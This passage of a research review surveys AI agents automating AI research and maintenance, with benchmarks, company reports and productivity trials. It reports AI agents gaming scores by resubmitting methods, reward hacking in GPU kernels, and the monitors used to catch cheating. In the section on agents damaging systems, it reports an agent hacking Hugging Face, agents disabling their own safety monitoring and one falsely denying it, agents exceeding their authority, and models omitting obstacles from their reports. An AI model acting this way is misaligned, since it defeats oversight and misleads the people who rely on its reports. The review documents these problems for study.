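A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), addressed some of these weaknesses. It tested whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could fix ten separate faults in small models, including deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents worked for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

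The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed, combined over three to five tests by a geometric mean. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and nothing on the third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is

$$\sqrt[3]{0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0} = 0$$

An agent therefore couldn't succeed by exploiting one easy test. A method also failed if it significantly lowered the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction following. A second Claude model read the code for every method before it ran and rejected any that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

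The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. All ten beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, which is better evidence of transfer than the April study produced.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. All of them had published on at least one of the faults. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults. After an average of 6.4 hours of work, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On three of them, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check on general ability.

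But the people had to submit an idea without seeing whether it worked, which would handicap most researchers, while the agents could try about 150 ideas and learn from each. Anthropic illustrates the result with deception, where the agents' best methods closed an average of 85% of the gap and all the human ideas averaged 20%. The agents' lead over the best human idea on deception was only about 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison, and see the agents as a source of promising methods for people to refine.

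Even so, the agents' model fees were lower than the cost of a researcher's time. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents running for 48 hours cost at most $960, plus the computing power for training. One researcher working for eight hours cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from the researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Human directions had helped in the April study, but mainly by keeping nine agents from all trying the same thing. In the August study, the agents began with a shared survey of the literature, and varied human ideas made no difference. A good literature search may therefore now do what the human directions did in April.

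Cheating was rarer than in April, or at least easier to catch. A monitoring model found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of those cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score, as the agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval had done. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the monitor might miss agents that try harder.

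In one trial, a weaker model trained a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. Its best attempt, out of more than 50, used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

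That result needs an important qualification, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced both figures. In this automated audit, called Petri, a model plays out difficult conversations with the model under test. Anthropic's own training had to prepare Opus 4.8 for far more than the ten faults in that audit. The trial also doesn't resolve April's failure to transfer a solution from a small model to a large one, because Sonnet 5 searched for its solution on the large model itself. It does show that an agent can do useful post-training on a production-grade model when it has a good automated test.

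### Writing a complete research paper

All these agents tried to raise a score that people had designed. The AI Scientist, built by Sakana AI and academic collaborators, covers more of the research process and gets much weaker feedback. It generates an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments, plots the results, writes the paper and reviews it. In one mode, people choose the topic by writing the code template it starts from. In the other, it searches more widely without a template.

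Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. One passed the first round of peer review. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so a team sending in three papers of average quality would have had a chance of

$$1 - 0.3^3 \approx 0.97$$

of getting at least one accepted. The AI Scientist's rate of one in three was below the workshop's average, although three papers are too few to measure a rate.

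Human experts reviewed the paper and found it good enough for that workshop. This was new for a machine-written paper, and it shows that AI systems can carry a project from idea to manuscript. The findings may still be wrong, because reviewers seldom rerun experiments and can miss a bug in the code or a run left out of the paper. An accepted paper also doesn't improve any AI system until somebody uses what is in it.

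Other research gives reasons to be cautious about favourable reviews. According to studies that Srikanth and colleagues cite, reviewers may rate research ideas from language models as more novel than those of human experts, but the advantage shrinks once the ideas are carried out. Automated research systems also tend to drift from the plan while writing the code, and to declare success too early. The AI Scientist's passing grade therefore fits quite well with Epoch AI's InnovationEval results, since a system can write a plausible paper before it can reliably invent a method that works.

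### Rewriting a research agent

AIDE², built by the company Weco AI, returns to tasks with numerical scores but changes the agent that does the research. Srikanth and colleagues describe two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a score to improve, and tries one solution after another until it has spent a fixed sum of money. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's own code, and the new version then attempts the same set of tasks. Its grade is its average score over the $T$ tasks:

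$$g(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{\text{private}}(\hat{x}_t)$$

Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the solution that agent $a$ submits for task $t$, and $r_t^{\text{private}}$ is that solution's score on data the agent never sees. If the grade beats the previous best, the outer loop keeps the rewrite and edits it next.

The private data matter a great deal, because about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the previous best on the visible scores but done worse on the hidden ones. A simpler loop like autoresearch, using only the visible score, would have kept them. The fixed budget prevents an agent from improving its grade just by spending more.

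In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of Weco's production agent, which the company's engineers had developed over two years. This was the most productive of three complete runs; the other two kept two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues don't give a total cost for the main run, but they call the further runs they would need for firmer conclusions prohibitively expensive.

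The seven changes are sensible engineering. The original agent always worked on its best solution so far, while the final one divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. In most steps it uses a standard rule called UCB1 and picks the strategy $j$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_j}}$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the strategy's average score, $n_j$ is how often the agent has tried it, and $n$ is the total number of tries. Suppose cautious edits average 0.70 over 20 tries and rewrites average 0.60 over 4. The rule gives cautious edits 1.26 and rewrites 1.86, so the agent tries another rewrite, because it knows less about how well they work.

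The final agent also stopped copying the full history of its attempts into every prompt. This made its prompts about 50 times shorter on some tasks, leaving more of the budget for new attempts. Another addition, a rule for avoiding lucky scores, never changed which solution the agent submitted. A third fixed a bug that crashed one task's scoring program whenever a single test case failed. That was helpful maintenance, but it may account for a little of the rise in the grade, since a working scorer raises the grade without making the agent a better researcher.

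Four outside benchmarks are a cleaner test because they were not used to choose the rewrites. The table gives each average with its standard error.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's production agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (data-science contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
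| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beats the starting agent on all four, so the improvements carry over to new tasks. It clearly beats the production agent only on ALE-Bench, where the starting agent was already level with the production agent. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the final and production agents are about equal. The weather result is intriguing because none of the selection tasks resembled weather forecasting, but it comes from one task and three attempts.

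The final harness also helped other models, but not in every case. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the final harness, higher than the 1796 that Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, scored with the starting harness. On MLE-Bench, Fable 5 did about equally well with either harness.

The reported fall in reward hacking, from 55% to 32%, comes from a separate test on kernels for graphics chips. The agents sped up kernels in an isolated timing test, and Srikanth and colleagues then used those kernels to train real networks. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but, in training, lost over half of that gain or crashed. With 38 combinations of kernel and network, the percentages correspond to 21 cases for the starting agent, 12 for the final agent and 15 for the production agent. The fall from 21 to 12 is encouraging, but the difference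 between 12 and 15 could easily be chance.

This definition does not require an attempt to cheat. For example, an agent that never sees the training run may honestly produce a kernel that works well only in the timing test. The lower rate may therefore reflect more robust work rather than greater honesty. One plausible cause is that the outer agent added a line to every coding prompt reminding the model that hidden data would decide its score. Srikanth and colleagues did not test which of the rewrites was responsible.

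### Whether a better agent makes better agents

Gains compound only if the improved system does the next round of improving, and does it better. The demonstrations differ in what they change, so their results could feed into later rounds in different ways.

| System | What it changes | What does the next round |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | A program | The same Gemini models, until Google trains new ones |
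| Anthropic's alignment agents | The training method or data for another model | The same Claude model |
| The AI Scientist | Nothing directly; it writes a paper | The same system |
| AIDE² | The harness of a research agent | Weco's production agent, except in one later test |
| Qwen models editing themselves | Their own weights | The original model in one experiment, the edited model in another |

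AlphaEvolve's feedback is real but weak, because training a Gemini model 1% faster does not in itself make the model better at finding the next saving. Anthropic's agents could have a more direct effect if the models they train then did alignment research, as Opus 4.8 does in the August study. But the version that Sonnet 5 trained was an experiment, and Chen and colleagues did not use it to do research.

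AIDE² looks like the clearest case of recursion because each accepted rewrite of an agent becomes the starting point for the next, but its main run doesn't meet the stricter definition of recursive self-improvement. Weco's production agent, which people had built, did all the rewriting in that run and never changed. The agent it rewrote got better at research tasks but didn't take over the job of improving agents.

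Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and had it run the outer loop to try to improve a copy of itself. For comparison, the production agent tried to improve the same starting agent. Each did three runs of 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the self-improved agent's runs and 0.782 for the production agent's. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

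The main run had also finished at 0.778, so different agents with different starting points ended up at nearly the same grade. The most likely reason is that every version of the inner agent in these runs used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a better harness can improve that model's performance only so much. If so, further progress on these tasks would require a better model, which takes far more computing power to produce than a new harness.

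## Reports of AI systems maintaining AI software and training runs

The agents in the demonstrations mostly tried to improve something that already worked, but much of the daily work of AI development is fixing things that have broken. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of a months-long training campaign on 504 GPUs, treats hardware failures as routine. Over 73 days, three of the cluster's 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times a machine dropped out of the pool for a job.

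Most evidence about AI agents maintaining AI software and training runs comes from companies describing their own operations. These reports cover real faults in important systems, which benchmarks can only imitate, but the companies choose which faults to report.

### The steps of a repair

Maintenance has six steps: noticing a fault, reproducing it, finding the cause, repairing it, confirming the repair, and preventing a recurrence. Suppose a training run stalls every few hours. An engineer sees the alarm, reproduces the stall on a few spare machines, and traces it to a new version of a network library. The engineer then reinstalls the old version, runs the job overnight to check that the stalls have stopped, and adds a test that would catch the same fault in future versions.

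Any of these steps can take a long time. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 428 failures on one company's training platform. Nine in ten required someone to read logs, and diagnosing an escalated failure took 34.7 hours on average. Some faults are hard to reproduce because they appear only at full scale. In the 504-GPU campaign, a storage bottleneck that slowed a job on about 60 machines did not show up in tests on two to four. Other faults never trigger an alarm. Of 1,000 bugs in four deep-learning frameworks, 24.3% produced wrong results without a crash.

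Agents now do much of the work of reproducing faults, finding their causes and writing repairs, sometimes with very little help. In the published cases, people or ordinary monitoring software usually noticed the fault first. Agents working alone often go wrong when confirming that a repair worked.

### A crash in tens of thousands of training jobs

The best-known case comes from Anthropic, where a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, changing one environment setting at a time, until it found that an obscure debugging flag (an optional switch that helps engineers find bugs) triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally take two to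 three days.

Assuming eight-hour days, that is a speedup of 8 to 12 times. Nobody tested how long an engineer would take on the same crash without Claude, so the human time is a guess, though the 34.7-hour average at another company makes it believable. A careful engineer would also change one setting at a time, so Claude's advantage probably came more from doing this quickly and without losing track than from any special insight into the fault. The engineer had already noticed the crash and decided it was worth investigating.

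In a second case, in April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API, the service through which other software uses its models, by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. At about 250 working days a year, that allows 1.25 days per fix, which is reasonable for bugs in unfamiliar code. Claude did not necessarily save Anthropic four years of labour, though, because the company presents the fixes as work that would not otherwise have happened. Agents can make it worthwhile to do maintenance that was previously too tedious to pay anyone for.

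Anthropic also uses Claude to prevent faults. An automated reviewer checks every proposed change to the company's code for bugs and security flaws before the change goes in. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site.

Those bugs had all got past the engineers who wrote and checked the code, so catching a third of them is a real gain. But it does not show that Claude reviews code better than people do, because the sample leaves out every bug that people caught, just as Anthropic's test of research judgement used only moments when the researcher had gone wrong. A reviewer could also catch a third of the bugs but raise so many false alarms that it wastes a lot of time. And because Claude now writes most of the company's code, an automated reviewer from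 the same model family may miss some of the same problems Claude missed when writing it.

Individual cases cannot show how often agents succeed. Anthropic reports a success rate for the most open-ended coding tasks, which include the crashed jobs. Claude succeeded at 76% of these tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. This definition is strict, but a judge reading a transcript may not know whether a repair failed a week later.

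### Faults that raise no alarm

Amazon uses a system called Plumbline to look for faults before a long training run begins. A coding agent plans and runs a series of checks on a newly released model and the software that will train it. One check fills every weight with an invalid value before loading the model, so that any weight the loading code skips is obvious. Another trains part of the model for a single step and compares the gradients $g$, which determine how training would change the weights, with gradients $g_{\text{ref}}$ from a separate implementation:

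$$s = \frac{\lVert g - g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}, \qquad \text{fail if } s > 4\max(F_1, F_2)$$

Here $F_1$ is the difference between two identical runs, and $F_2$ is the difference caused by using less precise numbers. If $F_1$ is 0.002 and $F_2$ is 0.005, the limit is 0.02. A component with a difference of 0.03 fails the check, even if the model's loss is falling normally.

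The agent chooses what to test but cannot change the pass mark. This is a sensible precaution, because Epoch AI saw agents in its invention test repeat runs until they got a lucky score. A second agent rebuilds each finding from the raw records. A person approves the plan, decides on critical changes and confirms every problem.

In September and October 2026, Plumbline found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, across three training frameworks and five models. It traced each to a cause and confirmed a fix or a workaround. Forty-two of the problems now have a fix or a report with the software's developers, but Wen and colleagues were the first to raise only eight of those. Much of the system's value is therefore in telling Amazon's teams about faults that others had already run into. The count also doesn't measure how many silent faults the checks missed.

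Noticing trouble early in a training run is harder. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave 11 language models the first 20% of real training runs, along with the runs' settings and code, and asked them to forecast the rest. On a scale where 0 means repeating the last value and 1 is a perfect forecast, the best model scored 0.66 on smooth loss curves, and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.62. But neither the models nor the statistical methods could reliably identify the runs that later failed.

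Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main reason. In a separate trial, a change to the code took effect only after the visible part of the run. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, given a description of the change, correctly predicted which of two runs would do better in all 36 pairs. The early part of a log may contain few signs of a later failure, in which case experienced engineers would struggle too. The study compared the models with statistical methods, not with engineers.

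On very large clusters, ordinary software detects most problems. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a system that monitors more than 10,000 GPUs and flags anomalies automatically, while engineers still confirm the root cause. In early trials, language-model agents cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to a few minutes. Even tens of minutes is far below the 34.7 hours in the other study, which covered only escalated failures, so speedups from different companies are hard to compare.

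### Fewer questions for colleagues at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports changes in how researchers seek help when their experiments break. Several teams used to hold office hours for these problems. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions so that it could spend the time improving its systems. Researchers also posted fewer questions each day in one of the main internal channels for technical help.

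The drop in questions is more convincing than a survey in which people say that AI helps them, because researchers with a broken experiment have a strong reason to go wherever the help is best. OpenAI knows of no other human-run support channel that took over the questions, though some could have moved to private messages. We also can't tell from the drop whether the agents' answers were right. A researcher might accept a workaround from an agent when a colleague would have found the underlying fault.

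Agents at OpenAI also did more work monitoring training and evaluation runs between January and August 2026. The company measures this by how much text its agents produce on each type of task in Epoch AI's list of research tasks. The amount of text rose for every type, but especially for monitoring runs and technical help. High-level planning remained a tiny share of the total.

Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. If agents had completed 70% of such tasks, for example, fewer than 35% would have succeeded without human help. An intervention could be anything from a small change of preference to a rescue, so some of these tasks might have succeeded without it. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, and its figures cover all research work, not only maintenance. Still,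 they suggest that an agent doing a day-long repair usually needs a person available to help.

### Rebuilding the software around the models

Maintenance also includes replacing old software before it becomes too slow or too hard to repair. In 2026, GitHub rebuilt the runtime, or harness, of its Copilot agent, and Copilot did much of the work. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes the rewrite, which the company could not have afforded before agents.

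The old Copilot runtime was written in TypeScript, a language common on the web, and the new one is in Rust, which usually runs faster. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines of code in about 14.5 weeks. GitHub replaced the runtime piece by piece so it could keep releasing updates, using an interface that let the old and new code call each other. Automated tests and human reviewers checked the changes, which were submitted in 128 pull requests (proposed sets of edits). By late August, the command-line version of Copilot was running on the new code, and GitHub (2026) described it as significantly faster. Its terminal interface is still in TypeScript.

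If those pull requests carried all the new code, they averaged about 6,250 lines each. Few people can check that much unfamiliar code closely, so GitHub must have relied heavily on its tests. Tests suit a rewrite because, for any input, the new program should do what the old one did.

One engineer, supported by a team, led most of the work to rebuild GitHub Copilot's runtime in Rust, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Headlines understated the team's role, crediting the rebuild to one engineer and $120,000 in model fees, as Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. In *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, Engineer's Codex (2026) lists similar projects at Shopify, X and Discord, and argues that AI has changed the economics of rewriting software.

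One project on that list supports another AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, which runs on Bun, a program that executes JavaScript. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to move Bun from the Zig language to Rust in 11 days. The move was meant to prevent mistakes in handling memory, which had caused many of Bun's bugs. The Rust compiler rejects most code with such mistakes before it can run. Willison (2026) considers it a crucial advantage that Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they worked just as well on the new version as on the old one.

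### Counting the repairs that failed

These companies all reported successes, and they would have had little reason to publish a story about an agent that spent two hours on a crash and found nothing. Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub also sell the agents whose work they describe.

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, published a fuller record of Copilot's ten months of work on the .NET runtime, the core of a widely used programming platform. The runtime is not AI software, but maintaining it is similar work, and the report includes rejected changes. Copilot submitted 878 pull requests, and the team accepted 535. Microsoft's reported success rate of 67.9% implies that the team rejected about 250 and had not yet decided on the other 90.

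Copilot was best at cleaning up and removing old code, where 84.7% of its attempts succeeded, and worst at improving performance, where 54.5% did. Some early failures came from the set-up. The success rate rose from 41.7% to about 71% after the team wrote proper instructions for building and testing the code. Almost two-thirds of the lines that Copilot added were tests. More tests should help to prevent faults from returning, but the team warns that a test written by an agent may treat a program's wrong behaviour as correct. Such a test would fail when somebody fixed the bug.

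Reviewing the agent's work became the main constraint on the .NET team, and Anthropic reports the same problem. A company can easily run more agents, but someone still has to decide which of their repairs to trust.

### Independent tests of operations work

Academic groups and smaller companies have tested agents on operations work for online shops, databases and business software, rather than for clusters that train AI. Agents do well in tests where they face one fault at a time and are told that something is wrong. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agents in *SREGym* (2026) correctly diagnosed up to 72.6% of faults and repaired up to 78.5%.

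Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *Incident-Arena*. They broke working applications in 20 ways and gave each agent an hour to repair one. An agent passed if the service recovered under continuing traffic, the repair survived a restart, and the agent stayed within its permissions without damaging data. The best combination of model and settings passed 64.3% of the time. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% across its settings and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54%.

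In 3,000 trials, the agents typically made their first correct change after 3.3 minutes, and in 55% of trials they made every change in the reference solution. But only 59% of those fully repaired systems passed. In about half of the failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog was still clearing. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, often because it kept working after the repair and undid its own work. Letting the models reason for longer raised the pass rate only slightly, from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, and more than doubled the cost.

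These agents were therefore much better at finding the right repair than at determining whether it had worked. An engineer watching the service could have prevented many of the failures by telling the agent to wait. This may explain why company reports show better results than independent tests do. The companies' engineers were there to choose the fault, correct the agent and decide when the job was finished.

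*SRE-Marathon* removes that help almost entirely. An agent looks after a live application for 90 minutes while about 60 faults come and go, with around six active at once. Leaving aside a penalty for forbidden actions, which no agent incurred, the score is

$$\frac{100}{N}\sum_{f=1}^{N} \frac{a_f + a_f b_f + a_f b_f c_f}{3}$$

where $N$ is the number of faults, and $a_f$, $b_f$ and $c_f$ are each 1 if the agent linked fault $f$ to the right alarms, found its cause and repaired it, and 0 if not. An agent that diagnosed every fault but repaired none would score 67. The best score was 41.3, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. A fixed set of rules with no language model achieved that 2.4%, and it also had the second-best score overall.

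This result is less bad for AI than it sounds. Tian and colleagues tested only two fairly cheap models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each fault lasted between four and twelve minutes, and the agents had less than two minutes at a time to work on everything. No people took the test, but an engineer facing six faults at once on that schedule would probably repair very few of them.

Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a 2026 test that directly compares people with automated systems at repairing databases. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, while the best automated system repaired 17.9%. Few results in this field favour people so strongly. The test covers one specialised trade and requires repairs to be safe as well as effective, but the result is a good reason to doubt that agents can generally replace the people who maintain complicated systems.

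### Agents that damage what they maintain

The access an agent needs to repair a system also lets the agent do harm. In one study that Fu and colleagues cite, coding agents given vague instructions for operations work exceeded their authority in 56 to 68% of runs. The most serious published failures come from OpenAI.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) that an OpenAI agent under test hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, catching OpenAI's staff unaware. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. On July 20, it temporarily shut down a service that its training depends on, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and many teams had to rearrange their work. An accurate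 estimate of the time that agents save in maintenance would have to subtract the time lost to episodes like this one, which a count of successful tasks would leave out.

Two smaller failures followed, which OpenAI described in October. In both, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, this is a dangerous fault in a maintainer, because people rely on monitoring to notice further problems.

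Agents can also give people a false impression by omitting something. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra not to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An engineer who reads that a job is finished has no reason to look for the file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, make these omissions much less common.

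## Surveys and timed trials of technical workers

Most of the time savings in company reports, like the one for Anthropic's crashed training jobs, are based on a guess at how long the work would have taken without AI. Researchers have two main ways to estimate that time. In surveys, they ask people how long their recent work would have taken without AI. In randomised trials, they randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI. The two sets of tasks should then be about equally hard, so a clear difference in the time they take is due to the AI.

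Technical workers surveyed in 2026 typically said that AI made them between 1.4 and 4 times as productive. But in the timed trials, which used 2025 tools, AI changed average working time by less than a fifth, and in the first trial it made people slower.

### What workers estimate

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and they put their average productivity gain from Claude at 50%. In March 2026, the company asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. The median answer was about 4 times as much. By November, staff were reporting about 12 times as much, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), which describes these as informal self-reports. The figures do not form a growth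 curve, because the questions and respondents changed along with the models.

Anthropic expects that the true figure for March was somewhat lower than 4, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. A month earlier, the company had relied on a weaker survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic relied mainly on the answers of 16 staff when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It agreed with the company that the risk was very low, but based that view on other evidence.

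Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) ran a more detailed survey of 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. METR asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful a person's work had become to that person, the team or its leaders. In one of the three value questions, workers estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, also without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answer was 3 times for speed, while the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

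People can become much faster without becoming much more useful. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week on a small website, which AI builds 30 times as fast as the researcher could, and does everything else unaided. Without AI, the same week's work would take

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9 \text{ weeks}$$

The researcher can truthfully report a speedup of 3.9 times, but if the website hardly matters, the week's work was worth little more than before. In the 2025 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude was extra in this way and would not have been done otherwise. The wording of the March poll should have excluded such work, but METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys still think of the tasks they actually did, including the extra ones.

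METR's own figures may also be too high. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. Seven respondents put their gain at ten times or more on at least two value questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them, and is confident that both overstated their gain. METR's employees gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew what METR had found when it timed people.

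### The 2025 trial

METR ran its first trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to METR (2026). Yet the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

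This result is out of date as a measurement of AI, because the developers were using models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It still matters as evidence about self-reports. In May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had both surveyed and timed the same people on the same measure.

It is harder to say how much to discount a survey from 2026. The developers' error was about 40 percentage points, which would barely change a claim of 4 times. As a ratio, it was $119/80 \approx 1.5$, which would reduce 4 times to about 2.7. There is no strong reason to think the error has stayed constant by either measure. Some of it came from inexperience with AI tools, which is no longer a problem at a company like Anthropic.

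### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). They therefore worked 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast as without AI, though both intervals include no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time.

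METR thinks the trial probably understates the gain from AI, because many developers no longer want to work without it. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

If developers withhold even a few tasks from a trial, it can miss most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts three of them to 1 hour each and the other seven to 9.5 hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 69.5, a saving of about 30%. If the developer withholds those three tasks from the trial, it covers only the other seven, where AI cuts the total from 70 hours to 66.5, a saving of 5%.

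The trial had other problems. Some developers did not finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably explains some of the refusals.

The refusals suggest that developers value AI highly, since METR was paying them to work on tasks they chose. But people may value AI because it makes work more pleasant. One developer compared coding by hand to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. In METR's survey, the median respondent would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate the salaries.

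In February 2026, METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. It is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI throughout, instead of assigning each task separately. Developers would then have less reason to keep particular tasks out of the trial, but even fewer might agree to take part.

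### Estimates from records of work

METR has also tried to estimate speedups from transcripts of people working with coding agents. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model read 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff members and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken to do the same work without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time the staff had spent gave time-savings factors of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

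These figures are best read as upper limits on the overall speedup, because they cover only the work that people chose to give to an agent. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours, then spends four hours in meetings, does 20 hours' worth of work in 8, which is 2.5 times as fast overall. The person with the largest saving ran more than two agents at once on average. METR's trials could easily miss gains from running several agents at once, because they timed one task at a time.

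The most useful estimate for AI researchers uses Anthropic's output of code. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as they had before coding agents. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what this implies if coding used to take up half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, a rise in code output by a factor $M$ then increases research output by

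$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

where $\beta$ is the share of time that went into coding. The exponent reflects the fact that extra code is worth less and less when the rest of the work has not sped up. The answer barely changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work than this model assumes.

Counting lines is a bigger weakness, because AI may write more lines than a person would for the same job, and some of the new code may have little value. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though that figure is very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times. Kwa then estimates an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1 times, using a version of the model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code. Kwa considers about 2.5 times a reasonable central estimate, but others at METR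 disagree.

That is probably the best available figure for AI researchers in spring 2026, and it suggests the poll's answer of 4 times was too high but not absurd. For software developers in general, the trials show only that AI probably speeds up their work, by an unknown amount.

Kwa's estimate came too early to test the later reports of a 12-fold uplift. These reports are informal, and such a large claim needs better support. Cotra finds them believable, because a rough calculation from the measured growth in the capability of Anthropic's models gives an uplift of about 10. An uplift that large would help more than giving every researcher nine assistants, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else.

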